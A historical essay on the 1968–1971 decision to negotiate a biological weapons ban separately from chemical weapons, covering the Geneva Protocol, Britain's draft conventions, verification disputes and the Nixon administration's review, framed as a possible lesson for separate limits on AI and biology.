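# Separating biological from chemical weapons negotiations, 1968–1971, and what it suggests for separate limits on AI and biology

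## Chemical and biological weapons controls before 1968

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. For more than forty years, governments had treated biological and chemical weapons as a single problem. The BWC came about because, between 1968 and 1971, they agreed to separate the two and settle biological weapons first. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993, almost 21 years after the BWC. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence face a similar choice between first agreeing on limits to AI systems' ability to help make biological weapons and holding out for a broader agreement on the most capable systems.

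### Two kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon is a toxic substance that kills or disables through its chemical action, together with its means of delivery. Examples are chlorine, mustard gas and the nerve agents. A biological weapon is a living organism or virus that causes disease in people, animals or plants, together with its means of delivery. Toxins fall between the two categories because they are poisons made by living organisms but are not themselves alive.

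In a resolution it proposed at the United Nations in 1969, Sweden distinguished chemical agents, which have direct toxic effects, from biological agents, which depend on their ability to multiply in the victim. This difference explains much of the contrast in their military uses. A nerve agent can disable a soldier within minutes, so a commander can plan an assault around it. An infection takes days to show, which is too slow for a battle already under way, though not for an attack on a city or a harvest. A chemical cloud thins out after release, whereas a contagious organism may spread to people far from the attack, including the attacker's own side.

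Chemical and biological weapons differ only in degree in how well their effects can be controlled. According to Zanders's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the president of the League of Nations' military advisory commission conceded in 1920 that war gases "could not be regulated and limited to any well defined area". The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969) warned that nobody could predict how long the effects of large-scale use of either weapon would last, and that the attacker would be in danger too.

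Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale and knew their effects. Gas caused over a million casualties and more than 100,000 deaths in the First World War, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, an official history of the BWC. Italy sprayed mustard gas over Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Ethiopia's emperor testified that it caused tens of thousands of casualties and decided the war. Japan used gas in China from 1937. Neither side used gas in combat in the Second World War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) lists fear of retaliation, general abhorrence and armies' lack of readiness as the usual explanations.

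The record of biological weapons use was thin and disputed. In 1969, the UN experts found no evidence that anyone had ever used biological agents as modern military weapons. A Soviet tribunal had already convicted Japanese servicemen of making and using them during the Second World War, yet the Soviet government declared in 1953 that no government had dared to use them in that war. Historians now accept that Japan used them in China.

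This history gave general staffs a reason to keep chemical weapons. The U.S. Department of State explains that many states kept them to deter a gas attack and to answer one if deterrence failed, and that these states would not readily disarm without reliable assurance that others had done the same. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a policy review, describes the Soviet chemical stockpile as large and militarily significant, though of uncertain size. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of the American documents, argues that both superpowers developed biological weapons for the same purpose as chemical ones, as a credible deterrent to the other side's. In 1968 it was still unclear whether a state could safely do without biological weapons.

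### The Geneva Protocol

Until the BWC, the main international restraint on chemical or biological weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925. It was a by-product of a conference on the arms trade. The American delegation proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons, but other states objected that this would not prevent the use of gas and would discriminate against countries that made none. The Americans then suggested a separate document based on a 1922 treaty against gas warfare, which had never entered into force because France disliked its clauses on submarines. Poland asked the conference to add bacteriological warfare. France thought the wording on gases and "analogous" materials already covered bacteriological warfare, but nobody objected to the addition.

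The text takes up barely a page. Its parties accept a ban on the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar substances, and extend the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". It leaves a great deal open:

- States may still develop, produce and stockpile both weapons.
- The parties bind themselves only towards one another. As Zanders points out, a party at war with a state outside the Protocol, or with an insurgent group, is free of the ban.
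- A party that suffers a chemical or biological attack may reply in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union were among the states that spelled this out in formal reservations, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, concludes that such reservations turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement.
- The Protocol contains no procedure for investigating a breach. When Italy, a party, used gas on Ethiopia, also a party, the League of Nations received ample evidence but set up no official fact-finding, and its sanctions had no appreciable effect.

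Governments also disagreed about what "other gases" meant. In 1930, Britain, with French support, took the phrase to include tear gas. The American representative objected that tear gas was humane and that it made no sense to ban soldiers from using what police used at home.

The United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it. The Protocol came off the Senate's calendar in 1947, and in 1952 the American government called it obsolete. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use such weapons first, so it seems unlikely that the government objected to the principle. SIPRI suspects that by the 1950s Washington was really worried that a ban on using these weapons might lead to a ban on using nuclear ones. In 1968 the United States, the most important military power in the West, had still not ratified the Protocol.

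Negotiators in the late 1920s and early 1930s tried to go further and ban preparations for chemical and biological warfare. Most experts thought this hopeless for chemical weapons, because civilian factories could make war gases and inspectors could not reliably distinguish this from civilian production. Governments also came to favour different rules for using the two weapons. A country attacked with gas would be allowed to retaliate with gas, but the ban on using biological weapons would have no exceptions. Britain included an absolute ban on biological use in a draft disarmament convention in 1933, the year Germany walked out and the talks collapsed. Britain returned to the idea of a stricter rule for biological weapons 35 years later, in 1968. Before then, nobody had suggested a separate treaty for them.

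### One subject, and no agreement

People continued to group chemical and biological weapons together after the Second World War. In 1947 the United States proposed a definition of weapons of mass destruction that included "lethal chemical and biological weapons" alongside atomic ones, and a UN commission adopted it the following year over Soviet opposition. The American delegate explained that the word "lethal" was meant to exclude such things as tear gas. Soldiers, lawyers and the public came to speak of chemical and biological warfare, or "CBW", as one thing. SIPRI's researchers began by studying biological weapons alone but found that they could not discuss them without also discussing chemical weapons.

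In 1948 the UN Secretary-General suggested that members study how to control chemical and biological weapons, but nuclear weapons took most of the attention and nobody followed up the suggestion. During the Korean War, North Korea and China accused American forces of dropping infected insects and gas bombs, giving dates, place names and casualty counts. The United States denied the charges and proposed an investigation by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Soviet Union rejected the Red Cross as biased and pointed to inquiries that sympathetic organisations had already made. In April 1953 the General Assembly voted for a five-country commission of inquiry, on condition that all sides accept it, but China and North Korea never replied. Most UN members found the charges unconvincing, but the dispute showed that there was no trusted way to check such claims.

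Another obstacle was that the great powers included chemical and biological weapons in much larger disarmament schemes. From 1959 they traded plans for "general and complete disarmament", the abolition by stages of nearly all armed forces. These plans usually left chemical and biological weapons to the second stage, so action on them had to wait until other disarmament had begun. The American delegate had defended the same approach in 1952, when he told the UN's Disarmament Commission that germ warfare belonged in a comprehensive programme and could not be dealt with satisfactorily as an isolated problem. By 1969 the US government was arguing that it could be dealt with separately.

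Another problem was verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping a treaty. The United States and its allies insisted on international inspection, while the Soviet Union insisted that each state police itself. There was one production ban with inspectors. West Germany renounced atomic, chemical and biological weapons in 1954 as a condition of joining the Western alliance, and an agency of the Western European Union inspected its plants and laboratories. But that was a promise by a defeated country to its new allies, and neither superpower was willing to accept the same terms from the other.

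### The Geneva committee

By the 1960s most of this bargaining took place in Geneva. The General Assembly had become unwieldy, and in 1959 the foreign ministers of the four main powers set up a committee of ten states, five from each bloc. Pressure from countries outside the blocs led the superpowers to add eight more in 1961, creating the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC). The same pressure led to another eight members in 1969, and the 26-state body was renamed the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD).

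| Group | Members from 1961 | Added in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Canada, France (did not take part), Italy, United Kingdom, United States | Japan, Netherlands |
| Soviet | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania, Soviet Union | Hungary, Mongolia |
| Non-aligned | Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden | Argentina, Morocco, Pakistan, Yugoslavia |

The American and Soviet representatives chaired the committee jointly, and their governments did most of the drafting. They consulted the other members, agreed on a text between themselves and brought it to the committee. Both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the treaty keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed were developed this way. A proposal from any other country, including Britain, therefore made no progress until both superpowers supported it.

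The CIA's *The Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1971), a secret memorandum written just before the decisive session, describes the three groups. The Soviet group met beforehand to settle its line, and its members kept to it, though Romania occasionally did not. Moscow presented the main drafts and had its allies offer the amendments it wanted. The Western group agreed on most things, but its members more readily offered their own ideas. The twelve non-aligned states never formed a bloc. Their most active figures were Alva Myrdal of Sweden and Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, whom the CIA thought good at needling the superpowers. Sweden also produced some of the committee's best technical work on verification. The non-aligned states could not force a treaty through, but they could make a bad one embarrassing in Geneva and in the General Assembly, which received the committee's reports each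 year.

### Why the subject came up in 1968

The completion of the NPT by the middle of 1968 removed an obstacle that American officials had deliberately placed in the way of an agreement on the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Two years earlier, Fisher's *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* had set out a draft policy on these weapons. His agency was worried about their spread and saw warning signs in Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. It still recommended that the United States seek no agreement to stop that spread, publicly or with Moscow, until it had a nuclear nonproliferation agreement. Wider bans would have to wait for adequate verification. Once the nuclear treaty was complete, the Geneva committee needed new business, and governments were looking for limited measures that might ease tension.

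The American use of tear gas in Vietnam, and of herbicides to strip vegetation and destroy crops, had meanwhile made the subject hard to avoid. In 1966 Hungary, with Soviet-bloc support, asked the General Assembly to demand strict compliance with the Geneva Protocol and to declare the use of chemical and biological weapons to destroy human beings an international crime. The United States and its allies had the text softened to a general call to observe the Protocol's principles, and Washington maintained that the Protocol covered neither tear gas nor herbicides. Most states disagreed. In 1969 the Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a Swedish resolution that treated all chemical agents with direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants as forbidden in war. Only Australia and Portugal voted with the United States. Britain, which had held since 1930 that the Protocol covered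 tear gas, then announced in February 1970 that it did not cover CS, the tear gas used in Vietnam.

An accident in Utah drew Americans' attention to chemical weapons. On 13 March 1968 an F-4 Phantom jet carrying 320 gallons of the nerve agent VX flew a classified test at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground. A spray nozzle malfunctioned, and the agent drifted into neighbouring Skull Valley, according to *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026). Axios' *Flashback* (2024) reports that about 6,400 sheep died within a week and another 600 that could no longer move or eat were slaughtered. The Army denied responsibility and paid the ranchers without admitting fault. Its own investigators were much more certain of the cause, but their report stayed classified for three decades. Utah History to Go's *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway* notes that the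 new environmental movement and the protests against the war added to the uproar. Further trouble followed over the transport, disposal and overseas storage of chemical weapons, and Congress began holding hearings.

The controversies over Vietnam and Dugway were both about chemicals, so the pressure on governments to act came mainly from concern over gas and defoliants, but the treaty they eventually signed dealt with germs and toxins. A less vocal group of scientists worried about biological weapons, fearing that advances in microbiology were making them a much more serious prospect than before the war.

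### From August 1968 to April 1972

The dates below come mainly from the U.S. Department of State and UNODA.

- **August 1968:** Britain submits a working paper in Geneva proposing a treaty on biological weapons first, an idea it had raised in July.
- **20 December 1968:** The General Assembly asks the UN Secretary-General for an expert report on both weapons.
- **1 July 1969:** The Secretary-General's report appears.
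- **10 July 1969:** Britain tables a draft convention on biological weapons alone.
- **August 1969:** The Geneva committee grows to 26 members.
- **19 September 1969:** The Soviet Union and its allies propose a single convention on both weapons.
- **25 November 1969:** President Nixon renounces biological weapons.
- **14 February 1970:** The United States extends the renunciation to toxins.
- **30 March 1971:** The Soviet Union and its allies table a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins.
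- **5 August 1971:** The United States and the Soviet Union submit separate but identical texts.
- **28 September 1971:** The Geneva committee concludes its negotiations.
- **16 December 1971:** The General Assembly commends the convention by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining.
- **10 April 1972:** The BWC opens for signature in London, Moscow and Washington.

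## Britain's proposal to ban biological weapons first, 1968–1969

### Where the idea came from

On 16 July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for disarmament, told the Geneva committee that it should consider biological and chemical weapons separately. Two weeks earlier he had still spoken of the two together and of updating the Geneva Protocol, according to Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, traces the idea of separating them to an October 1967 meeting between Britain's Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, relying on John R. Walker's archival history *Britain and Disarmament*. Zanders credits no individual with the idea, and the British archives hold no explanation of how it became government policy in 1968.

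Britain had first considered building on the Geneva Protocol. That would have meant an argument with the United States, which had not ratified the Protocol, was using tear gas in Vietnam and denied that this was chemical warfare. Egypt had also resumed gas attacks in Yemen at the end of 1966, and the State Department was trying to limit criticism of Egypt. Chemical disarmament would need intrusive inspection, which the Soviet Union opposed. Zanders infers that these difficulties may have persuaded British planners that a biological treaty had a better chance.

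The Americans also objected to a biological treaty without verification, and warned London that they would feel obliged to attack one. As a compromise, Britain would submit a paper of ideas for study instead of a treaty text, and the United States eventually agreed to a UN study of chemical weapons. British officials added that public concern at home would force them to submit a draft treaty in January 1969, but they didn't submit it until July.

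In July 1968, a working party of Britain's Defence and Overseas Policy Committee reviewed the Foreign Office paper on "microbiological warfare" that became the British submission. Several senior officials had serious misgivings about the lack of verification. An early version assigned the investigation of alleged attacks to the World Health Organization, but the Minister of Health replied that the organisation's constitution did not allow it. He preferred a panel of UN experts, which would also keep arguments about Vietnam out of the organisation's conferences.

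The Ministry of Defence's aims are harder to establish. In December 1968 a researcher at the International Institute for Peace and Conflict Research (1968), the Stockholm institute better known as SIPRI, wrote to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson about the ministry's "strong opposition" to Mulley's initiative. The researcher guessed that the ministry did not want talks in Geneva to increase the pressure on the United States to clarify its own policy. Both the report of opposition and the guess about its motive came from an outsider. Zanders mentions officials' doubts about verification but not this motive.

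There is also little evidence that Britain was protecting chemical weapons of its own. *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007) cites a report in *The Times* that Britain had dumped 25,000 tons of phosgene and mustard ammunition at sea between 1955 and 1957. Britain did have an interest in tear gas, which police in Northern Ireland used for the first time in August 1969. That month Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, urged Mulley to restate Britain's 1930 view that the Protocol covered tear gas. He thought this would not reduce support for the biological treaty. Six months later the government announced that the Protocol did not cover the tear gas CS. It seems more likely that Britain separated the negotiations to avoid a quarrel with its main ally over chemical weapons than to keep a chemical arsenal of its own.

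### The working paper of August 1968

Mulley submitted a four-page working paper, ENDC/231, on 6 August 1968. It listed elements that a treaty might contain and gave a reason for each, but it included no treaty language.

Britain began from the view that the Geneva Protocol needed strengthening. In August 1969 Ambassador Porter, Mulley's colleague in Geneva, criticised the Protocol for binding different countries to different things, because some parties had made reservations and some claimed not to be bound towards states outside it, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1969). Britain noted in the working paper that states had broken the Protocol several times with gas, whereas biological use "has never been established". That wording did not take account of Japan's attacks in China.

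Britain suggested that a new convention should do the following:

- **Ban use completely.** States would declare biological warfare "of any kind and in any circumstances" contrary to international law and a crime against humanity. They would promise never to engage in it, which would rule out retaliation in kind.
- **Ban production and possession.** The Protocol did neither.
- **Encourage openness.** States would reveal more about their work in the field.
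- **Investigate complaints.** A body of experts under UN auspices would look into any allegation that had enough evidence behind it to need an answer. Parties would have to cooperate, and the Security Council would hear of any failure to comply.
- **Support the victim.** Parties would back appropriate action under the UN Charter to counter the use or threat of biological weapons.

Mulley told the committee that the investigators could examine any breach of the convention, including secret production. Only states could complain, and they would have to supply evidence. He deliberately left open who would appoint the investigators, but said they should include experts in microbiology and experts in how an attacker might deliver the agents.

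The proposal to support victims came from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had promised to help any non-nuclear party that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, and the Security Council had welcomed the promise. Foreign Office lawyers doubted that this model suited a biological treaty, which would not divide its parties into those with the weapon and those without. Mulley used the same fact to argue for putting the duty into the treaty itself, since "we are all on the same footing". His proposal would have given all parties the same obligations, but states did not have equal biological weapons capabilities in 1968. According to minutes quoted by Guthrie, an official told a Pentagon meeting in August 1969 that the United States was producing some biological agents, though not in the form of munitions.

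### The case for separation

The government summarised its reasoning in a White Paper, Cmnd 4113, in July 1969. It thought that going beyond the Geneva Protocol would be harder for chemical weapons than for biological ones, and that international opinion on chemical weapons was less clear. Britain therefore proposed a UN expert report on chemical weapons and a treaty on biological weapons. The report would give the committee a scientific basis for later limits and focus public attention on the subject.

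Lord Shepherd, a Foreign Office minister, gave Parliament the same practical reason, saying Britain was "more likely to make progress if we treated these two as separate subjects", according to Hansard. He added that the need was perhaps greater for biological weapons because of the consequences of using them. Porter was more forceful in Geneva in August 1969, calling a biological weapon "a living weapon which seeks out people to destroy them". He argued that it was the only weapon that could multiply, and that its effects were therefore likely to be indiscriminate as well as horrifying.

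Porter's description fits contagious diseases best. Anthrax multiplies inside its victim but rarely spreads from person to person, and a toxin does not multiply at all. His argument still gave Britain a definition that did not depend on how many people a weapon might kill, and a reply to delegates who held that no line could be drawn between biological and chemical weapons.

Britain would also give up little under a biological ban. A defence minister told the Commons in March 1968 that Britain did no work on munitions for spreading disease and limited its research to defence (Hansard, 1968). In June, another confirmed that Britain reserved the right to retaliate with chemical and biological weapons (Hansard, 1968). Britain was therefore offering to give up a legal right to retaliate with biological weapons that, by its ministers' account, it was not preparing to exercise in 1968.

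Critics disputed the claim that separation was necessary. Lord Brockway, who welcomed the British draft, asked Shepherd whether opinion had moved far enough in the past year for one convention to cover both weapons. Shepherd answered that parties to the biological treaty would undertake to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. In Geneva, the Egyptian delegate, Khallaf, pointed out that Britain itself thought an agreement on chemical weapons was not too far off, and he saw no reason why the committee could not tackle both at once. The SIPRI letter objected on different grounds, arguing that the two should stay together as long as there was any chance that the United States would accept a broad ban on first use. It also rejected the argument that biological weapons deserved separate treatment because nobody had yet developed the hardware to deliver them.

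Porter answered the general complaint by arguing that stopping work on a biological treaty would not bring a chemical one any sooner. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the two negotiations are independent, but it does not address the fear that governments would lose interest in chemical weapons after settling the easier problem.

### The draft conventions of 1969

Mulley submitted a full draft, ENDC/255, on 10 July 1969, nine days after the UN experts' report appeared. Porter introduced a revision on 26 August.

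| Subject | Draft of 10 July | Revision of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Use (Article I) | Parties promise never to use agents that cause death or disease by infection or infestation in people, animals or crops | Adds agents that cause damage; recognises promises that parties have already made under other treaties |
| Possession and research (Article II) | Parties may not make or acquire agents without a peaceful justification, or equipment for their hostile use; they may not conduct or permit research aimed at making such agents; they must destroy or convert stocks within three months | Rewords the peaceful justification to allow for defences such as vaccines |
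| Complaints (Article III) | A party that believes it is the victim of an attack complains to the UN Secretary-General; other complaints go to the Security Council | Requires evidence for complaints to the Council as well |
| Assistance (Article IV) | Parties state their intention to help a victim if the Council concludes that an attack has taken place | Leaves the article alone but adds the right of self-defence to the accompanying resolution |
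| Chemical weapons (Article V) | Parties negotiate in good faith to strengthen limits on the use of chemical weapons | Removes the words "the use of" |

The draft also left obligations under the Geneva Protocol intact. It had no expiry date, but a party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

Article II prohibited agents "of types and in quantities" that had no independent peaceful justification, without listing forbidden organisms. Laboratories need live cultures to develop vaccines and study disease, so an outright ban on dangerous organisms would have stopped useful work. A test of purpose avoids this and also covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered. But an investigator who finds a culture must still decide what its owner intends to do with it. The rule on research raised the same problem, because it depended on what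 the research was "aimed at". The July draft did not cover toxins, because they cause neither infection nor infestation.

In the revision, Britain added "damage" to death and disease so that the ban would cover insects such as locusts and Colorado beetles, which an enemy might release to ruin crops without infecting them. Britain also used the revision to respond to Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, who wanted to protect the right to develop defences. Porter accepted vaccines and other passive measures, but wanted to limit the exception to steps that reduced an attack's effect on a country's own population.

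Myrdal and Khallaf both doubted that the treaty needed a ban on use, since the Geneva Protocol already had one. Porter defended Article I on two grounds. It would give every party the same obligation, whatever reservations it had made in 1925 or later. It would also give the investigators a precise rule to apply. Britain therefore kept the article and added a clause to show that it did not replace earlier promises. (Negotiators later dropped the ban on use from the final treaty, and Article IV survived in altered form as Article VII.)

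Mulley described Article IV as providing help for the victim without obliging anyone to act against the attacker. Some governments feared the article might weaken the right of self-defence, so Porter then added a reference to that right in the draft Security Council resolution. Zanders thinks the addition made Britain's purpose less clear, since "assistance" could now mean either medical aid or military support.

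Britain changed the chemical clause because Myrdal noticed that it committed parties to less than Britain said it did. The July version mentioned only limits on use, so parties could have complied without discussing a ban on production or possession. Porter said Britain had not intended this. He revised the clause so that it was no longer limited to use, but he would not add production and possession because, he said, no existing constraints covered them. Parties would now negotiate "in good faith on effective measures", much as the nuclear powers had promised to do about disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Khallaf said that even a stronger pledge along Swedish lines would not persuade him to accept a treaty on biological weapons alone. The clause set no deadline and no penalty for failure, so its value depended on whether governments wanted to keep negotiating.

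### A ban without inspectors

Porter told the committee that verification in the usual sense "is not possible in the biological weapon field", and mentioned earlier studies by SIPRI and by the Pugwash movement of scientists. Peaceful laboratories and weapons programmes use much the same organisms and equipment, and Britain did not want controls to hamper research or industry. It proposed instead to deter breaches through rapid investigation of complaints and the prospect that other countries would help the victim.

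This works better for a ban on use than for a ban on possession, because a country that has been attacked wants investigators to come and can let them in, while a country with a secret factory wants to keep them out. Mulley acknowledged this when he introduced the draft, saying that automatic investigation would be impossible where the accused government controlled access. The Secretary-General could investigate such cases only if the Security Council asked him to. Zanders believes that the Council's advance promise to consider complaints was meant to stop a permanent member from using its veto. But a promise to consider a complaint does not oblige anyone to vote for an investigation. Both superpowers could still veto one, so the draft offered the least protection against the countries most able to run a secret programme.

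Khallaf argued that Britain had given up on controls too early. A weapon passes through several stages between development and use, and he thought checks at some of them could give warning before an attack. He feared that without adequate control the ban would be "purely fictitious". Britain's own experience gave him some support. In December 1968 a defence minister told the Commons that arms control officials from the Western European Union had visited the chemical and biological establishments at Porton during the previous eighteen months, according to Hansard (1968). The visits suggest that a willing government could open its laboratories to foreign officials, but they do not show whether inspectors could uncover the programme of an unwilling one.

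Some options also lay between full inspection and none. The SIPRI researcher thought that safeguards "a lot less than perfect" might still be adequate, and noted Swedish suggestions for public scrutiny followed by "verification by challenge", meaning checks prompted by suspicion of a particular country. Britain's own working paper had proposed more openness, which was the closest its plan came to routine checking. Britain abandoned that proposal in 1969, when Sweden took up a similar idea and Porter replied that Britain now considered openness a matter for each country's internal rules, because it would be extremely difficult to write into a treaty.

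The case for an unverified ban depends on how much a cheat would gain. If biological weapons are of little use to an army, a state that honours the ban loses little when another breaks it, and can still deter an attack by other means. Ministers put more weight on how terrible the weapons were, which makes undetected cheating sound more dangerous. The two views are consistent if biological weapons threaten civilians far more than they help soldiers. That was a reasonable but untested judgement in 1968. It also explains why Britain could accept an unverified biological ban and still think a chemical ban would be harder. Armies knew that gas worked, so a secret stockpile of it would give a cheat a greater advantage.

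### First reactions in Geneva

The United States at first cautiously favoured separation. Its delegate saw "some net gain" in treating the two weapons separately, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Ninety-Second Meeting* (1968), though he would support a UN study of either or both. India wanted the study to cover both because they were "equally evil" and in some cases hard to tell apart. Poland had already proposed a study of both, with Soviet support. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Ninety-Fourth Meeting* (1968) shows that the committee recommended a study of both weapons on 28 August 1968. Britain had wanted a study of chemical weapons to accompany its biological treaty, but this study dealt with the two weapons together, and by August 1969 delegates were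 searching the finished report for reasons not to separate them.

The Americans also wanted a working group to report on verification before anyone drafted a ban on possession. The SIPRI researcher thought Washington might be playing for time, hoping everyone would forget the subject, or might be trying to get other governments used to discussing biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. The American remark about a "net gain" is consistent with the second explanation, while the private warnings to London suggest that the Americans were also genuinely concerned about verification.

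Commonwealth leaders welcomed the British proposal in January 1969, but the Geneva committee remained sceptical. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, had said the previous August that most members did not accept that the Geneva Protocol was obsolete. In July 1969 he rejected a separate biological treaty, which he saw as a way to postpone a chemical ban indefinitely, and two months later the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a single convention. Myrdal was more encouraging, calling the British draft a "valuable partial solution" and suggesting that the committee use it as the starting point for work on eliminating both kinds of weapon. According to Zanders, most delegations disputed the separation itself and paid little attention to the details of the draft.

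On 3 July 1969, a week before Mulley tabled the draft, the head of the American delegation, James Leonard, read the committee a message from President Nixon that did not mention the British proposal. Speaking for his delegation, Leonard said the United States was "not clear in our own minds" whether a separate biological agreement was desirable. In May, Nixon had ordered a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons, and officials had until September to complete it.

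## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969–1970

### Laird's request and the review

The review that ended the American biological weapons programme began at the Pentagon's request. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked the National Security Council, where the president meets his senior foreign policy and military advisers, to study the country's chemical and biological weapons immediately. Laird expected criticism of both programmes to grow, according to Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a collection of the declassified papers. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, shared the concern and ordered the study on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). He wanted officials to assess the threat from other countries' weapons, the usefulness of America's own and the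 case for ratifying the Geneva Protocol.

According to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), the Army's biological programme had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site at Dugway, and a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas that made agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. National Security Council staff found no coherent national policy on what such programmes were for. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) called his administration's study the first thorough review of the subject at presidential level. He had sat on the council for eight years under Eisenhower and recalled that people there considered the subject taboo.

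Laird said at a staff meeting that summer that it was important to stop using the term "CBW", because it lumped together a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a calendar of the American documents. The Pentagon's contribution to the study then ran late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that the delegation in New York would be in considerable difficulty if the government still had no position.

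The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, had finished its own study that summer, recommending that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the existing stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. He also urged wide publicity for any such decision, to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, had been sending him papers arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had little use. By late October the scientists and Laird wanted much the same policy, for partly different reasons.

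### What biological weapons were good for

On 30 October Kissinger chaired a meeting of officials from the departments concerned to prepare options for Nixon. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show how divided the Pentagon was. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who wanted to keep a full biological capability. Laird, their civilian superior, was preparing to recommend research for defence only, and every other agency came to support that position.

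The Joint Chiefs mainly argued that being able to retaliate with biological weapons would help deter an enemy from using them, and would give the president an option besides conventional and nuclear weapons if one attacked with them anyway. Vannoy added that a strict agreement limiting nuclear weapons might one day leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological capability that it could not match. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later told Nixon that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but would need two or three years to reopen if the government closed it. Wheeler also thought it would be hard to verify what biological weapons an enemy had.

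The Chiefs made a separate case for incapacitating agents, which make people ill but usually do not kill them. Vannoy imagined American forces taking an island after spreading an agent that caused a high fever, starting within two to four days and lasting a week or more. When Kissinger asked whether it would kill people who were already weak, Vannoy accepted that some would die, possibly children, the elderly and the sick. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, doubted that anyone had enough data to say how well such an attack would work.

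The opponents thought biological retaliation too slow to be useful. The victim of an attack would first have to notice it, then organise a counterattack and wait for the enemy to fall ill. DuBridge estimated two weeks for the first infections to show and another two to retaliate. Nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic attack, and Kissinger asked why anyone would need germs once both sides were using nuclear weapons. Vannoy answered that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. When Kissinger asked how he could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe, Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared.

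None of this shows that biological weapons were ineffective. Vannoy said that they would be highly effective against civilians, and nobody contradicted him. When Kissinger asked whether a country could acquire them before nuclear weapons, everyone agreed that it could. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American programme, notes that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had come to fruition. The weapons probably had little value for the United States in particular because it already had a nuclear arsenal. A poorer country might have valued them more, which gave Washington a reason to want everyone else to give them up too.

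### The meeting of 18 November

Kissinger's briefing paper for Nixon, which Mauroni reprints, listed four options for biological weapons: keep everything, keep only incapacitating agents, keep research for both attack and defence, or keep research for defence and to guard against surprise. Kissinger recommended the last. An early draft of the final decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969), appears to date from the day before the council met, and it already included sending the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. The staff may simply have been preparing for the likeliest outcome, but that outcome seems to have been in little doubt.

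The council met for an hour and three-quarters on the afternoon of 18 November. Nixon opened by calling it a difficult and unpleasant subject about which they had little real knowledge. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had little to add, and his notes for the meeting described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as very limited. Wheeler then set out the Chiefs' case for keeping the biological stockpile, which he measured in pounds rather than tons.

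After DuBridge questioned the value of retaliation, Wheeler conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they wanted a minimal defensive research programme. The minutes are terse, and he may have been describing a fallback position. Either way, nobody was now arguing hard for biological weapons. The Chiefs cared much more about chemical weapons, and Wheeler had spent most of his time on them. He argued that nobody had ever used chemical weapons first against a country that had them, and that the United States needed modest stocks close to where it might have to fight.

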